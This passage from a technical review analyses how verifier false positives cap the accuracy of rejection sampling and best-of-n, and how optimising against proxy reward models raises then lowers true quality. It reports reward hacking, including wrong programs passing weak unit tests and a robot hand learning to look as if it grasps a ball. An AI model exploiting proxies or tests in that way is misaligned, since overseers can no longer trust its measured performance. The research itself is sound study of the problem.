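Halving the false-positive rate raises the limit from 79% to 89%. But at the original false-positive rate, the limit is only 32% on a problem that the base model rarely solves. The limit depends on both the generator and the verifier because acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer was correct before verification by $t/f$, which is 9 at the original rate. To reach 79% on the harder problem with $t$ still at 0.9, the verifier would need a false-positive rate of about 1.2%.

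The limit for a whole benchmark is the average of the limits for its individual problems, which can be much lower than the limit the formula gives for the average $p$. Suppose the base model solves half the problems 55% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, so its average accuracy is 30%. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, the limits for the two halves are 92% and 32%, which average 62%, while the formula gives 79% for $p = 0.3$.

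Researchers have used verifiers to choose among sampled answers since at least 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues introduced GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, in a paper on training verifiers. Interest in drawing many more samples grew after Brown and colleagues published *Large Language Monkeys* in 2024. According to Iyengar's summary of that paper, coverage rose roughly as a power law in the number of samples for mathematics, code and formal proofs, while majority voting and reward-model selection levelled off well below it. The MATH figures in the first section come from the paper's samples.

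### What the ROC curve determines

Many verifiers output a score instead of a verdict, and the user chooses the threshold for acceptance. Each threshold has its own $t$ and $f$, and plotting $t$ against $f$ gives the ROC curve. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that for a given problem, this curve and the base model's accuracy $p$ completely determine how well rejection sampling and best-of-n perform.

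For rejection sampling, accuracy at any threshold is the formula above with that threshold's $t$ and $f$, and the average number of draws is $1/(tp + f(1-p))$. A stricter threshold lowers both rates, so it helps only if it raises the ratio $t/f$. On the graph, this ratio is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the chosen point on the curve. If the curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right, a stricter threshold never lowers the ratio. As the threshold approaches its strictest setting, the ratio approaches the slope of the curve at the origin. If that slope is $m$, accuracy approaches

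$$\frac{mp}{mp + (1-p)}$$

False positives limit accuracy unless the verifier scores some correct answers above every wrong one. In that case, a strict enough threshold accepts only correct answers, and accuracy reaches 100%.

Best-of-n has no threshold, but its accuracy also follows from the curve. Let $\psi(F)$ be the chance that a random draw fails the threshold whose false-positive rate is $F$. Best-of-n goes wrong when one of the $n$ draws is a wrong answer and the other $n-1$ all score lower, so its accuracy is

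$$1 - (1-p)\, n \int_0^1 \psi(F)^{n-1}\, dF$$

When $n$ is large, $\psi(F)^{n-1}$ is negligible except near $F = 0$, so again only the start of the curve matters. Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-n and rejection sampling approach the same limit.

In an invented example, two verifiers, X and Y, grade answers as high, medium or low. They differ only in how they grade wrong answers.

| Grade | Correct answers (X and Y) | Wrong answers, X | Wrong answers, Y |
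|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Medium | 60% | 9.5% | 7% |
| Low | 10% | 90% | 90% |

If the base model is right 30% of the time, and best-of-n breaks ties at random, the results are as follows.

| Method | Average draws | Accuracy with X | Accuracy with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling, accept high or medium | 2.9 | 79% | 79% |
| Best-of-3 | 3 | 59% | 58% |
| Rejection sampling, accept high only | 10.7 (X), 9.0 (Y) | 96% | 81% |
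| Best-of-11 | 11 | 88% | 80% |
| Best-of-100 | 100 | 96% | 81% |

Rejection sampling is more accurate than best-of-3 at similar compute because it keeps drawing answers only until one gets a high grade. Best-of-3 always draws three, even if the first gets a high grade. 29% of the time, all three get a low grade and it has to return one of them. Dorner and colleagues prove that with a concave ROC curve, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of draws. However, the compute best-of-n needs is known in advance and it can generate all its answers in parallel, while rejection sampling may run for a long time on a hard problem.

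The two verifiers give almost the same accuracy at around three draws, but their limits are 15 points apart. Someone who tested only small budgets could not tell which verifier would be better with more compute. Dorner and colleagues prove that any accuracy observed for rejection sampling up to some budget is consistent with verifiers whose accuracy eventually goes to 0 and with others whose accuracy eventually goes to 100%. Assuming a concave curve rules out the decline, but if accuracy is still rising at that budget, the limit can be anywhere from the current level to 100%. They prove similar results for best-of-n.

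Pairwise accuracy would not have helped much either. Given one correct and one wrong answer, X ranks the correct one higher 91% of the time and Y 90%, counting a tie as half. If this rate is $A$, going from one draw to best-of-2 raises accuracy by exactly $p(1-p)(2A-1)$, so $A$ is the only property of the verifier that matters at $n = 2$. With unlimited draws, only the slope of the ROC curve at the origin matters, which is 60 for X and 10 for Y.

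A concave curve also rules out over-optimisation by best-of-n on these tasks, because accuracy then never falls as $n$ grows. Accuracy can peak and then fall only if the curve gets steeper somewhere, as when a small group of wrong answers gets the highest scores. Real verifiers differ in how reliable their highest scores are. Iyengar compared selection by the highest score from Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers, with selection by language-model judges. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, taking the highest score gave 86–93% accuracy, against about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, it gave about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge call.

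Dorner and colleagues tested their formulas with Qwen3 and Llama models as generators and verifiers, using 1,000 responses to each of a few GSM8K questions. The predicted accuracies closely matched the simulated ones. But the ROC curves and the simulations came from the same responses, so the match mainly confirms the algebra and doesn't show how well the formulas predict new data. Their runs on the full GSM8K and MATH500 test sets are more informative. Rejection sampling was ahead at low compute, and the difference vanished at higher compute. On GSM8K, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed equally well at first, but their performance then diverged.

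The same limit may apply to reinforcement learning. Dorner and colleagues show that if the reward is 1 for answers that score above a threshold and 0 otherwise, the best policy under a KL penalty approaches the output distribution of rejection sampling as the penalty goes to zero. A model trained to this optimum would produce accepted answers directly, with the same proportion of wrong ones as rejection sampling. Their result describes the optimum, and they suggest only cautiously that trained models would reach it.

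*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* derives the same plateau from a different starting point. It compares an algorithm with the best policy whose coverage coefficient is at most some bound. When the bound is tight, the best policy can only be slightly better than the base model, so the gap between the algorithm and that policy is small. As the bound loosens, the gap first grows, then may shrink if the verifier is good enough, and finally stays constant. The paper attributes the height of this plateau to Youden's index, $t - f$, but the index alone does not determine it. For $p = 0.3$, a verifier with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ and one with $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0$ both have an index of 0.8, but their limits are 79% and 100%. Substituting the definitions into the paper's formula gives exactly the false-positive limit from the start of this section.

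### Unit tests as verifiers

The clearest measurements of the limit come from code. HumanEval and MBPP are benchmarks of short programming tasks, each with a few unit tests that run a program on chosen inputs and check the results. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the standard of correctness. It sampled at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+ from models released in 2024 or earlier, of which GPT-4o was the strongest.

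One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A program by CodeGen-6B, a small code model, did this but also converted every number to an integer. It passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed the extended tests, which included a decimal number.

Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when a weaker model wrote them. For several models, the share of wrong programs was so large that even unlimited resampling could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP+ tasks, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong.

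Iyengar used the same data and found that the false-positive rate rises with the strength of the generator, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval+. This is consistent with the earlier study because the two papers define the false-positive rate differently. Iyengar's rate is $f$, the share of wrong programs that pass. The earlier study's rate is the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is one minus the limit, and it can fall even as $f$ rises. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time with $f = 1.5\%$, a strong one is right 90% of the time with $f = 31\%$, and the tests accept every correct program. Then 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. $f$ probably rises because a weak model's errors are often obvious, while a strong model mostly fails on details that a short test suite misses.

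A verifier's false-positive rate on one generator can't be assumed to hold for another. Adjusting the threshold for each generator may be enough to correct for this in reward models, but a fixed set of unit tests has no threshold to adjust. Iyengar compared two Llama 3.1 models on MATH-500 and found that, at a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When the threshold was reset for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did.

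### When wrong answers have a cost

The success rate as defined so far never falls with more attempts, because returning no answer and returning a wrong answer both count as failures. If a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, the best number of attempts can be small even with unlimited compute.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* tested this on HumanEval with up to 200 attempts per task. A correct program scored 1 point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost points, and a task where no program passed scored 0. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models shown. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero.

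Programs accepted in later attempts are more likely to be wrong because the system solves the easy tasks in the first few attempts and spends the later ones on hard tasks, where false positives make up more of the accepted programs. The study illustrates this with a simplified model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. An accepted program is therefore correct 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% of the time on a hard one.

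One can calculate from these figures that the first attempt returns a correct program on 56% of all tasks and a wrong one on 11%. The second attempt adds correct programs on another 8.5% of tasks and wrong ones on 6.1%, and the third adds 2.8% and 3.9%. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the system should stop after one. Whenever the harm is more than about 0.6 of the benefit, some finite number of attempts is best, because nearly all the tasks that remain are hard.

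So the value of the output can peak and then fall, even though the success rate only levels off. How soon it peaks varies a lot between models. The share of wrong programs rose steeply with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and the study found no intuitive explanation for the difference. The right penalty for a wrong program depends on the application. A subtle bug in security software could do far more damage than the program is worth, while a programmer who reviews every suggestion may lose only a few minutes.

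A verifier that rejects too many correct answers can also lower the success rate when the system has few attempts. Iyengar studied a coding agent on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, using a language model to score the agent's proposed fixes. With one attempt per issue, requiring a score of at least 0.5 reduced the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the system could not try again when the verifier rejected a correct fix. The best policy was to use no verifier with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

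### Which model should check which

Language models can verify each other's answers without special training. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks of mathematics, logic, puzzles and factual knowledge. They define verifier gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's accuracy without a verifier. In the first case in the table at the start of this section, the gain is 49 points. If the solver were right 95% of the time, the same verifier would add only about 4 points, so a small gain does not by itself mean the verifier is poor.

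To check the measure, they ran rejection sampling with up to ten attempts on all 144 pairings of twelve models. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement, with a stronger correlation at ten attempts than at three. However, they calculate gain over a whole benchmark at once, which gives more weight to easy problems because the verifier accepts more answers to them. In the earlier example, where half the problems are easy and half are hard, 79% of all accepted answers are correct, but unlimited rejection sampling on each problem gives 62%. Verifier gain is therefore more reliable for comparing pairs of models than for estimating how well a pair will do.

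Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a verifier in a different model family. Models that solved more problems were more accurate verifiers overall, but they were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or others in their family. Their false-positive rate was slightly lower with solvers from other families. Lu and colleagues found that the gain from verification shrinks as the solver's and verifier's answers become more alike, which suggests that a verifier tends to miss mistakes it would make itself.

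They also suggest that reasoning models gain little from self-checking because these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. This explanation remains a hypothesis because a keyword count can show that checking is common but can't show whether it works.

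### Spending compute on the verifier

All these limits assume a fixed verifier, but a developer could raise them by using a larger verifier, writing more tests, or asking several judges about each answer. For example, the extended test suites of HumanEval+ reject many programs that the original tests accept, so using them as the verifier would raise the limit.

Repeated judging would nearly remove the limit if the judges' errors were independent. With $p = 0.3$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, requiring a majority of three judges would raise the limit from 79% to 94%, and a majority of nine to 99.8%. In practice, judges tend to make the same mistakes, so as the number of judgments grows, the majority's false-positive rate approaches the share of wrong answers that most judges would accept.

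Iyengar measured this with eight language-model judges, calling one at random each time and taking the majority verdict. On MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The success rate changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and success rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64. The average limit on GPQA rose from 57% to 64%, which still left a large gap. Extra calls raise the limit on a problem only if they increase $t/f$, and a developer can't know in advance whether they will.

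The extra calls also use compute that could have produced more answers. Singhi and colleagues (2025), whose results Iyengar summarises, found that the best number of solutions grows roughly as the compute budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of verifications per solution as the budget to the power 0.39. A hundred times the compute should therefore go to about 14 times as many solutions and 6 times as many verifications of each. When Iyengar adapted the rule to new settings, it was within 0.05 points of the best allocation on MATH-500 but lost 1.2 points on GPQA. Fitting the success formula to a small set of labelled examples gave allocations within 0.8 points of the best one in hindsight in every setting, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Even a good allocation can't correct errors that all the judges share.

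### When proof checkers remove the limit

If $f = 0$, every accepted answer is correct, so the limit is 100% for any problem where the verifier accepts some of the base model's correct answers. The chance of success after $N$ draws is $1-(1-tp)^N$, so rejecting some correct answers only slows the search. With $p = 0.05$ and $t = 0.5$, a hundred draws succeed 92% of the time.

Proof checkers, which check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, come close to this ideal. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* treats them as verifiers without false positives. It notes that a checker could in principle reject every correct solution the model produces, for example by running out of time, though it is unclear whether this happens in practice.

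The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may differ from the original question. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, note that translating ordinary mathematical statements into formal ones remains a significant challenge. If a translation drops a condition, a valid proof can establish the wrong result, and the false-positive rate for the original question is no longer zero.

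Comparing final answers with a reference is a weaker check. Wang and colleagues use "false positive" for a solution with the right final answer but flawed reasoning, such as a misapplied theorem or two errors that cancel out. People who read the solutions step by step found false positives across open models, benchmarks and search methods, and drawing more samples did not reduce the problem. Language models, including GPT-4o (2024), were poor at detecting the flaws. These flaws don't matter if only the final answer is needed, but if people want sound reasoning, a check on the final answer has a false-positive rate above zero, and the limit applies again.

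## Over-optimisation measured against a stand-in for human judgment

Most requests to a chatbot have no unit test or reference answer, so measuring the true reward means asking people. Tracking how it changes during optimisation takes a great many judgments, because the effects are small and each point measured needs its own sample. To avoid this expense, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead of people and treated its scores as the true reward. This let them measure directly whether output quality peaks and then falls, and many later studies reuse their design.

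### A reward model in place of annotators

The stand-in, or gold reward model, has 6 billion parameters and comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project to train language models to follow instructions using human feedback. The experiment has four steps:

1. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters, from the GPT-3 family and already fine-tuned on human-written answers, writes pairs of responses to the same prompts.
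2. The gold model scores both responses, and the higher score always wins. This produces 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers keep 10,000 for testing.
3. They train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000.
4. They optimise the language model's output against one proxy at a time, using best-of-n or PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm), and score the results with the gold model.

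The optimisation never uses the gold scores. Gao and colleagues shifted all scores so that the unoptimised language model has an average score of zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

They print best-of-n's answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a proxy of 12 million parameters. Some of them are:

| Draws $n$ | Answer returned | Proxy score | Gold score |
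|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | a description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | a definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score for a single prompt fluctuates, but its average over many prompts rises smoothly to a maximum and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

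### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula describes the average gold score $R$ for each method. Both formulas use $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curves, and each method has its own. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain.

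For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which reaches zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Substituting this into the formula gives a peak height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper labels the predicted maximum scores $\alpha/2\beta$, but that is the value of $d$ at the peak.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which reaches zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The bracketed term in the formula equals $\beta$ there, so the peak height is $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

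Suppose best-of-n has the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The gold score then peaks at 1.25, at a KL of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws. It returns to zero when $d$ has doubled, at a KL of 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion draws. Best-of-n with such a proxy could therefore lose part of its gain, but doing worse than no optimisation would take impractically many draws. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gold score returns to zero at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the KL of the peak, which training can reach.

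Larger proxies have a smaller $\beta$ under both methods. For best-of-n, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both change smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fits every proxy size and only $\beta$ changes. Halving $\beta$ doubles the height of the best-of-n peak and moves it to four times the KL. The reinforcement learning peak is more sensitive to $\beta$ because $\beta$ appears in an exponent. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.333 to 0.286 raises the peak from 2.5 to 3.5 and moves it from a KL of 55 nats to 148.

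If the formulas hold, a better reward model delays the decline but does not prevent it, because any positive $\beta$ produces a peak. Independent, normally distributed noise in the scores would not produce a peak. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer responses were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

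Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. For best-of-n, they chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and only then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, where it predicted the new scores well. However, that increase in $n$ only raises $d$ from 2.4 to 3.2. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the constants to the early part of each curve and checked the rest, but they had already seen whole curves when they chose the formula. This formula also can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but a version with a finite slope extrapolated worse.

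They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, and fitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ requires gold scores, which a real project lacks. A developer therefore can't use these laws to decide when to stop optimising.

### Data, validation loss and the size of the generator

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Validation loss, the average negative log-probability that a reward model gives to held-out choices, is 0.693 for random guessing. Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered it to 0.684 and did not change the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655 and gave a much better gold score. Above the 2,000-comparison threshold, more data always helped, and larger proxies generally improved faster. Larger proxies did not need much less data to pass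 the threshold, but Gao and colleagues say this contradicts other internal results and may be specific to their setup.

They also guessed that two proxies with the same validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. They found what they call weak evidence for this when they plotted validation loss against the gold score at $n = 1{,}000$.

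A replication with open models suggests that validation loss can't identify which of several similar reward models will over-optimise, though it may separate a badly undertrained model from a good one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and trained five proxies on identical data, changing only the random seed. The proxy with the highest validation loss did not over-optimise under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did.

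Gao and colleagues optimised language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although Gao and colleagues had thought the larger model might exploit the proxy sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

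### Why equal KL is not equal optimisation

The score took far more KL to peak, and then to decline, under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. Without a penalty, the KL in reinforcement learning grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step starts from the model that the last one produced.

A language model can also change in ways unrelated to reward. Suppose the starting model opens one answer in twenty with "Certainly", and training makes it do so every time. If the word affects neither reward model's score, the gold and proxy scores stay the same, but the KL divergence is log 20, or about 3 nats, the same as for best-of-53. Best-of-n avoids this because it changes a response's probability only according to the rank of its score. Conversely, a small, targeted change can greatly affect behaviour while adding little KL divergence.

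Gao and colleagues also compared the methods at equal proxy score, where the curves look much more alike. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but later reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n. So although reinforcement learning appears less efficient in terms of KL, it gave better output by the gold model's standard, provided that training stopped near the peak.

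Whether a flexible or a restricted method does better can depend on where the proxy's errors are, because restricting the search protects only against errors that the restricted method can't exploit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates this exactly for a toy problem with a handful of possible outputs. In one case, the proxy overrates outputs that are bad and initially rare. A flexible method that can shift probability to any output raises the true reward from 0.31 to 0.67, but the reward then falls to 0.40. A restricted method with one adjustable parameter can't concentrate on those rare outputs, and ends at 0.60. In the other case, the proxy's largest error is on an output that is already common, and the restricted method exploits it too, with a true reward of only 0.04.

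### What a KL penalty does

Gao and colleagues left the usual KL penalty out of their main experiments, then tested it at several strengths using a language model and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller KL, so its effect on the gold score resembled that of stopping training early.

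The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL, so it widened the gap between proxy and gold scores without improving the output. However, Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move from a recent version of the model. This limit seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, though they could not explain why.

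Coste and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a single proxy trained on noisy labels. A penalty strong enough to eliminate over-optimisation also significantly lowered the gold score.

### The same pattern without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods train the language model on preference comparisons without first fitting a reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\tau$, which multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. Rearranging this gives the reward for which a language model $\pi$ would already be optimal:

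$$r(x,y) = \tau \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for the prompt}$$

Substituting this implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry formula, where the constant cancels, gives a training objective for the language model itself.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that these methods can over-optimise even though they have no separate proxy score to exploit. They trained Pythia models (a family of open language models) of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, and ran each method at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 then judged how often the models' summaries were better than those in the dataset.

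As KL increased, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fits these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in $d$, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fits about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate, but they don't show that the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula is right.

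The implicit reward's pairwise accuracy can also be measured, but it was a poor predictor of output quality. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. For IPO, the two were weakly correlated, but only because larger models did better on both. Among IPO models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that many different language models can fit a finite set of comparisons equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses that are equally likely at first. One annotator prefers the first to the second, and another prefers the second to the first. The DPO loss is then lowest when these two responses are equally probable. A model that gives each of them 50% meets this condition, but so does a model that gives both almost nothing and nearly always returns the third,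 which no annotator has seen. They also trained a small network on a single comparison in a toy problem, and all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. This shows that the failure is possible, but not how much of the decline in the summaries it accounts for.

Length is also part of the problem. Smaller models relied more on length, a simple feature that correlates with preference in the data. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

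### Replications and revisions with newer models

The synthetic design remains common because human evaluation is expensive. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), for instance, relabelled 30,000 comparisons with a gold model based on Llama3-8B to test a new training method. Other recent studies use the design to examine the laws themselves.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues instead recorded the height of the peak for each proxy, meaning the highest average gold score at any $n$ up to 8,192. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

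This maximum grew in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$ plus a constant, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two, but growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57%. Under the square-root formula, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about four fifths as much as going from 600 to 6,000. More preference data therefore keeps raising the attainable quality, but each tenfold increase adds slightly less than the last. The theory also suggests letting the KL budget grow with $\log M$.

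In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested reward models that write their verdict as text, using creative writing as the task. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its labels, then used each judge to pick the better story in each pair that a language model wrote during DPO training. Some judges gave only a verdict, and others reasoned first.

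The gold rating peaked here too. With a reasoning judge trained on the gold labels and a language model, each of 4 billion parameters, it reached 803 Elo points (a rating scale based on wins and losses) and then fell to 501. An off-the-shelf judge of the same size, without that training, had brought its language model to 542 by that point. Anyone who compared only the final models would conclude that training the judge did harm, even though the trained judge produced the higher peak.

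Larger judges generally led to higher gold ratings, even when they were larger than the language model being trained. Weaker KL penalties also led to higher gold ratings over the range tested. The ratings peaked at 1,122 with the weakest penalty and 357 with the strongest. A strong penalty may prevent the model from improving in runs this short.

The results for generator size differ from those of Gao and colleagues. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter language model peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion one at about step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of the run, at about step 460. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger models may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but did not test this. They also compared models by training step, whereas Gao and colleagues compared theirs at equal KL. With judges that gave only a verdict, larger language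 models reached higher ratings at every size.

### Repeating the cycle with fresh comparisons

The reward model stays fixed throughout all these experiments. In practice, developers often collect new comparisons on the latest model's responses, train a new reward model and start another round. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of repeating this process. If $k$ rounds together cover a distance $d$, with the same constants in every round and distances that add up, the final gold score is $\beta d \log k$ higher than after a single round over the same distance. If $d is the distance at which a single round would peak, that round's gold score is $\beta d$, and four rounds would give about 2.4 times as much.

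In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a small Pythia model and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. After one round, the gold score turned negative beyond about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. For most methods, the gains diminished after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained under every design.

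The best approach was to train each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and to restart the language model from its original version. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest version, the language model did not recover after over-optimising in the second round. The estimate by Gao and colleagues assumes that each round continues from the last, so this result is a reason to be cautious about relying on it. The result does not refute the formula, which divides a fixed distance into short steps, because Wolf and colleagues trained for long enough to over-optimise within a round.

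### What the gold score can miss

A gold reward model is itself a learned model, often with nearly the same architecture as its proxies. If both score long or confident answers too highly, optimisation can make the output worse for people while the gold score keeps rising. In the riddle, for example, the gold score rose from 0.48 for the best-of-10 answer, "A sponge", to 0.55 for the best-of-30,000 answer, the definition of a pothole. Most people would say that the right answer had been replaced with a wrong one.

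Raychev and colleagues found similar signs in their stories. In one setting with a high gold rating, 94% of the stories began with the same line. Their gold model also rated language models trained by verdict-only judges above those trained by reasoning judges, by 135 and 269 points in two settings. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 69% and 82% of comparisons. A different, larger judge did not show the same clear preference. It chose the verdict-only side in 17 of 40 comparisons in the first setting and 25 of 40 in the second. These samples are small, and the second judge is also a Qwen3 model.

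Gao and colleagues point out that annotators sometimes choose what only appears to match their intent. In an earlier experiment, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. Even a gold model that perfectly reproduced the annotators' judgments would score this as a success.

The noise-free labels are another simplification. Gao and colleagues tried drawing labels at random according to the gold scores, but went back to fixed labels because the results were noisier. Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels in some of their experiments because, they report, human annotators typically agree with each other only 60–75% of the time. They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws and clearly saw the average gold score fall only when the labels were noisy. The gold score fell more readily in their PPO runs. The evidence for a peak is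 therefore stronger for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n at a practical number of draws, at least when labels are clean.

Aouad and colleagues also tried noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones, and their rule for the peak still fitted well. But random noise like this partly averages out as the data grow, whereas if most annotators share a bias, the reward model learns it more reliably from more comparisons.

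Gao and colleagues measured their constants on GPT-3-era models and proxies of at most 3 billion parameters. The 2026 experiments extend the pattern to newer models, but Aouad and colleagues did not train a language model against their proxies, and Raychev and colleagues used language models of at most 8 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their laws may not hold for models that can.

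## Experiments that vary reward-model accuracy

The most direct test of the accuracy claim is to swap one reward model for another, keep everything else fixed, and compare the output.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen et al., 2024) reports that language models did best when trained with moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. Chen and colleagues trained the language models on QA-FEEDBACK, a question-answering dataset, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They based the reward models on Longformer, a language model designed for long texts.

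This result is evidence against the claim that more accuracy is always better, but it doesn't show that the lower accuracy itself helped. Reward models that differ in accuracy usually differ in other ways too. For example, later checkpoints from a training run may also spread their scores more widely or have started to memorise the training data. Reinforcement learning results also vary with the random seed, so a small advantage could be due to chance. Two other groups have tried to separate accuracy from these other properties.

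### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, varied accuracy by flipping a different share of the training labels for each of ten reward models. They trained all ten from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 105,000 comparisons. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs of gold model and proxy.

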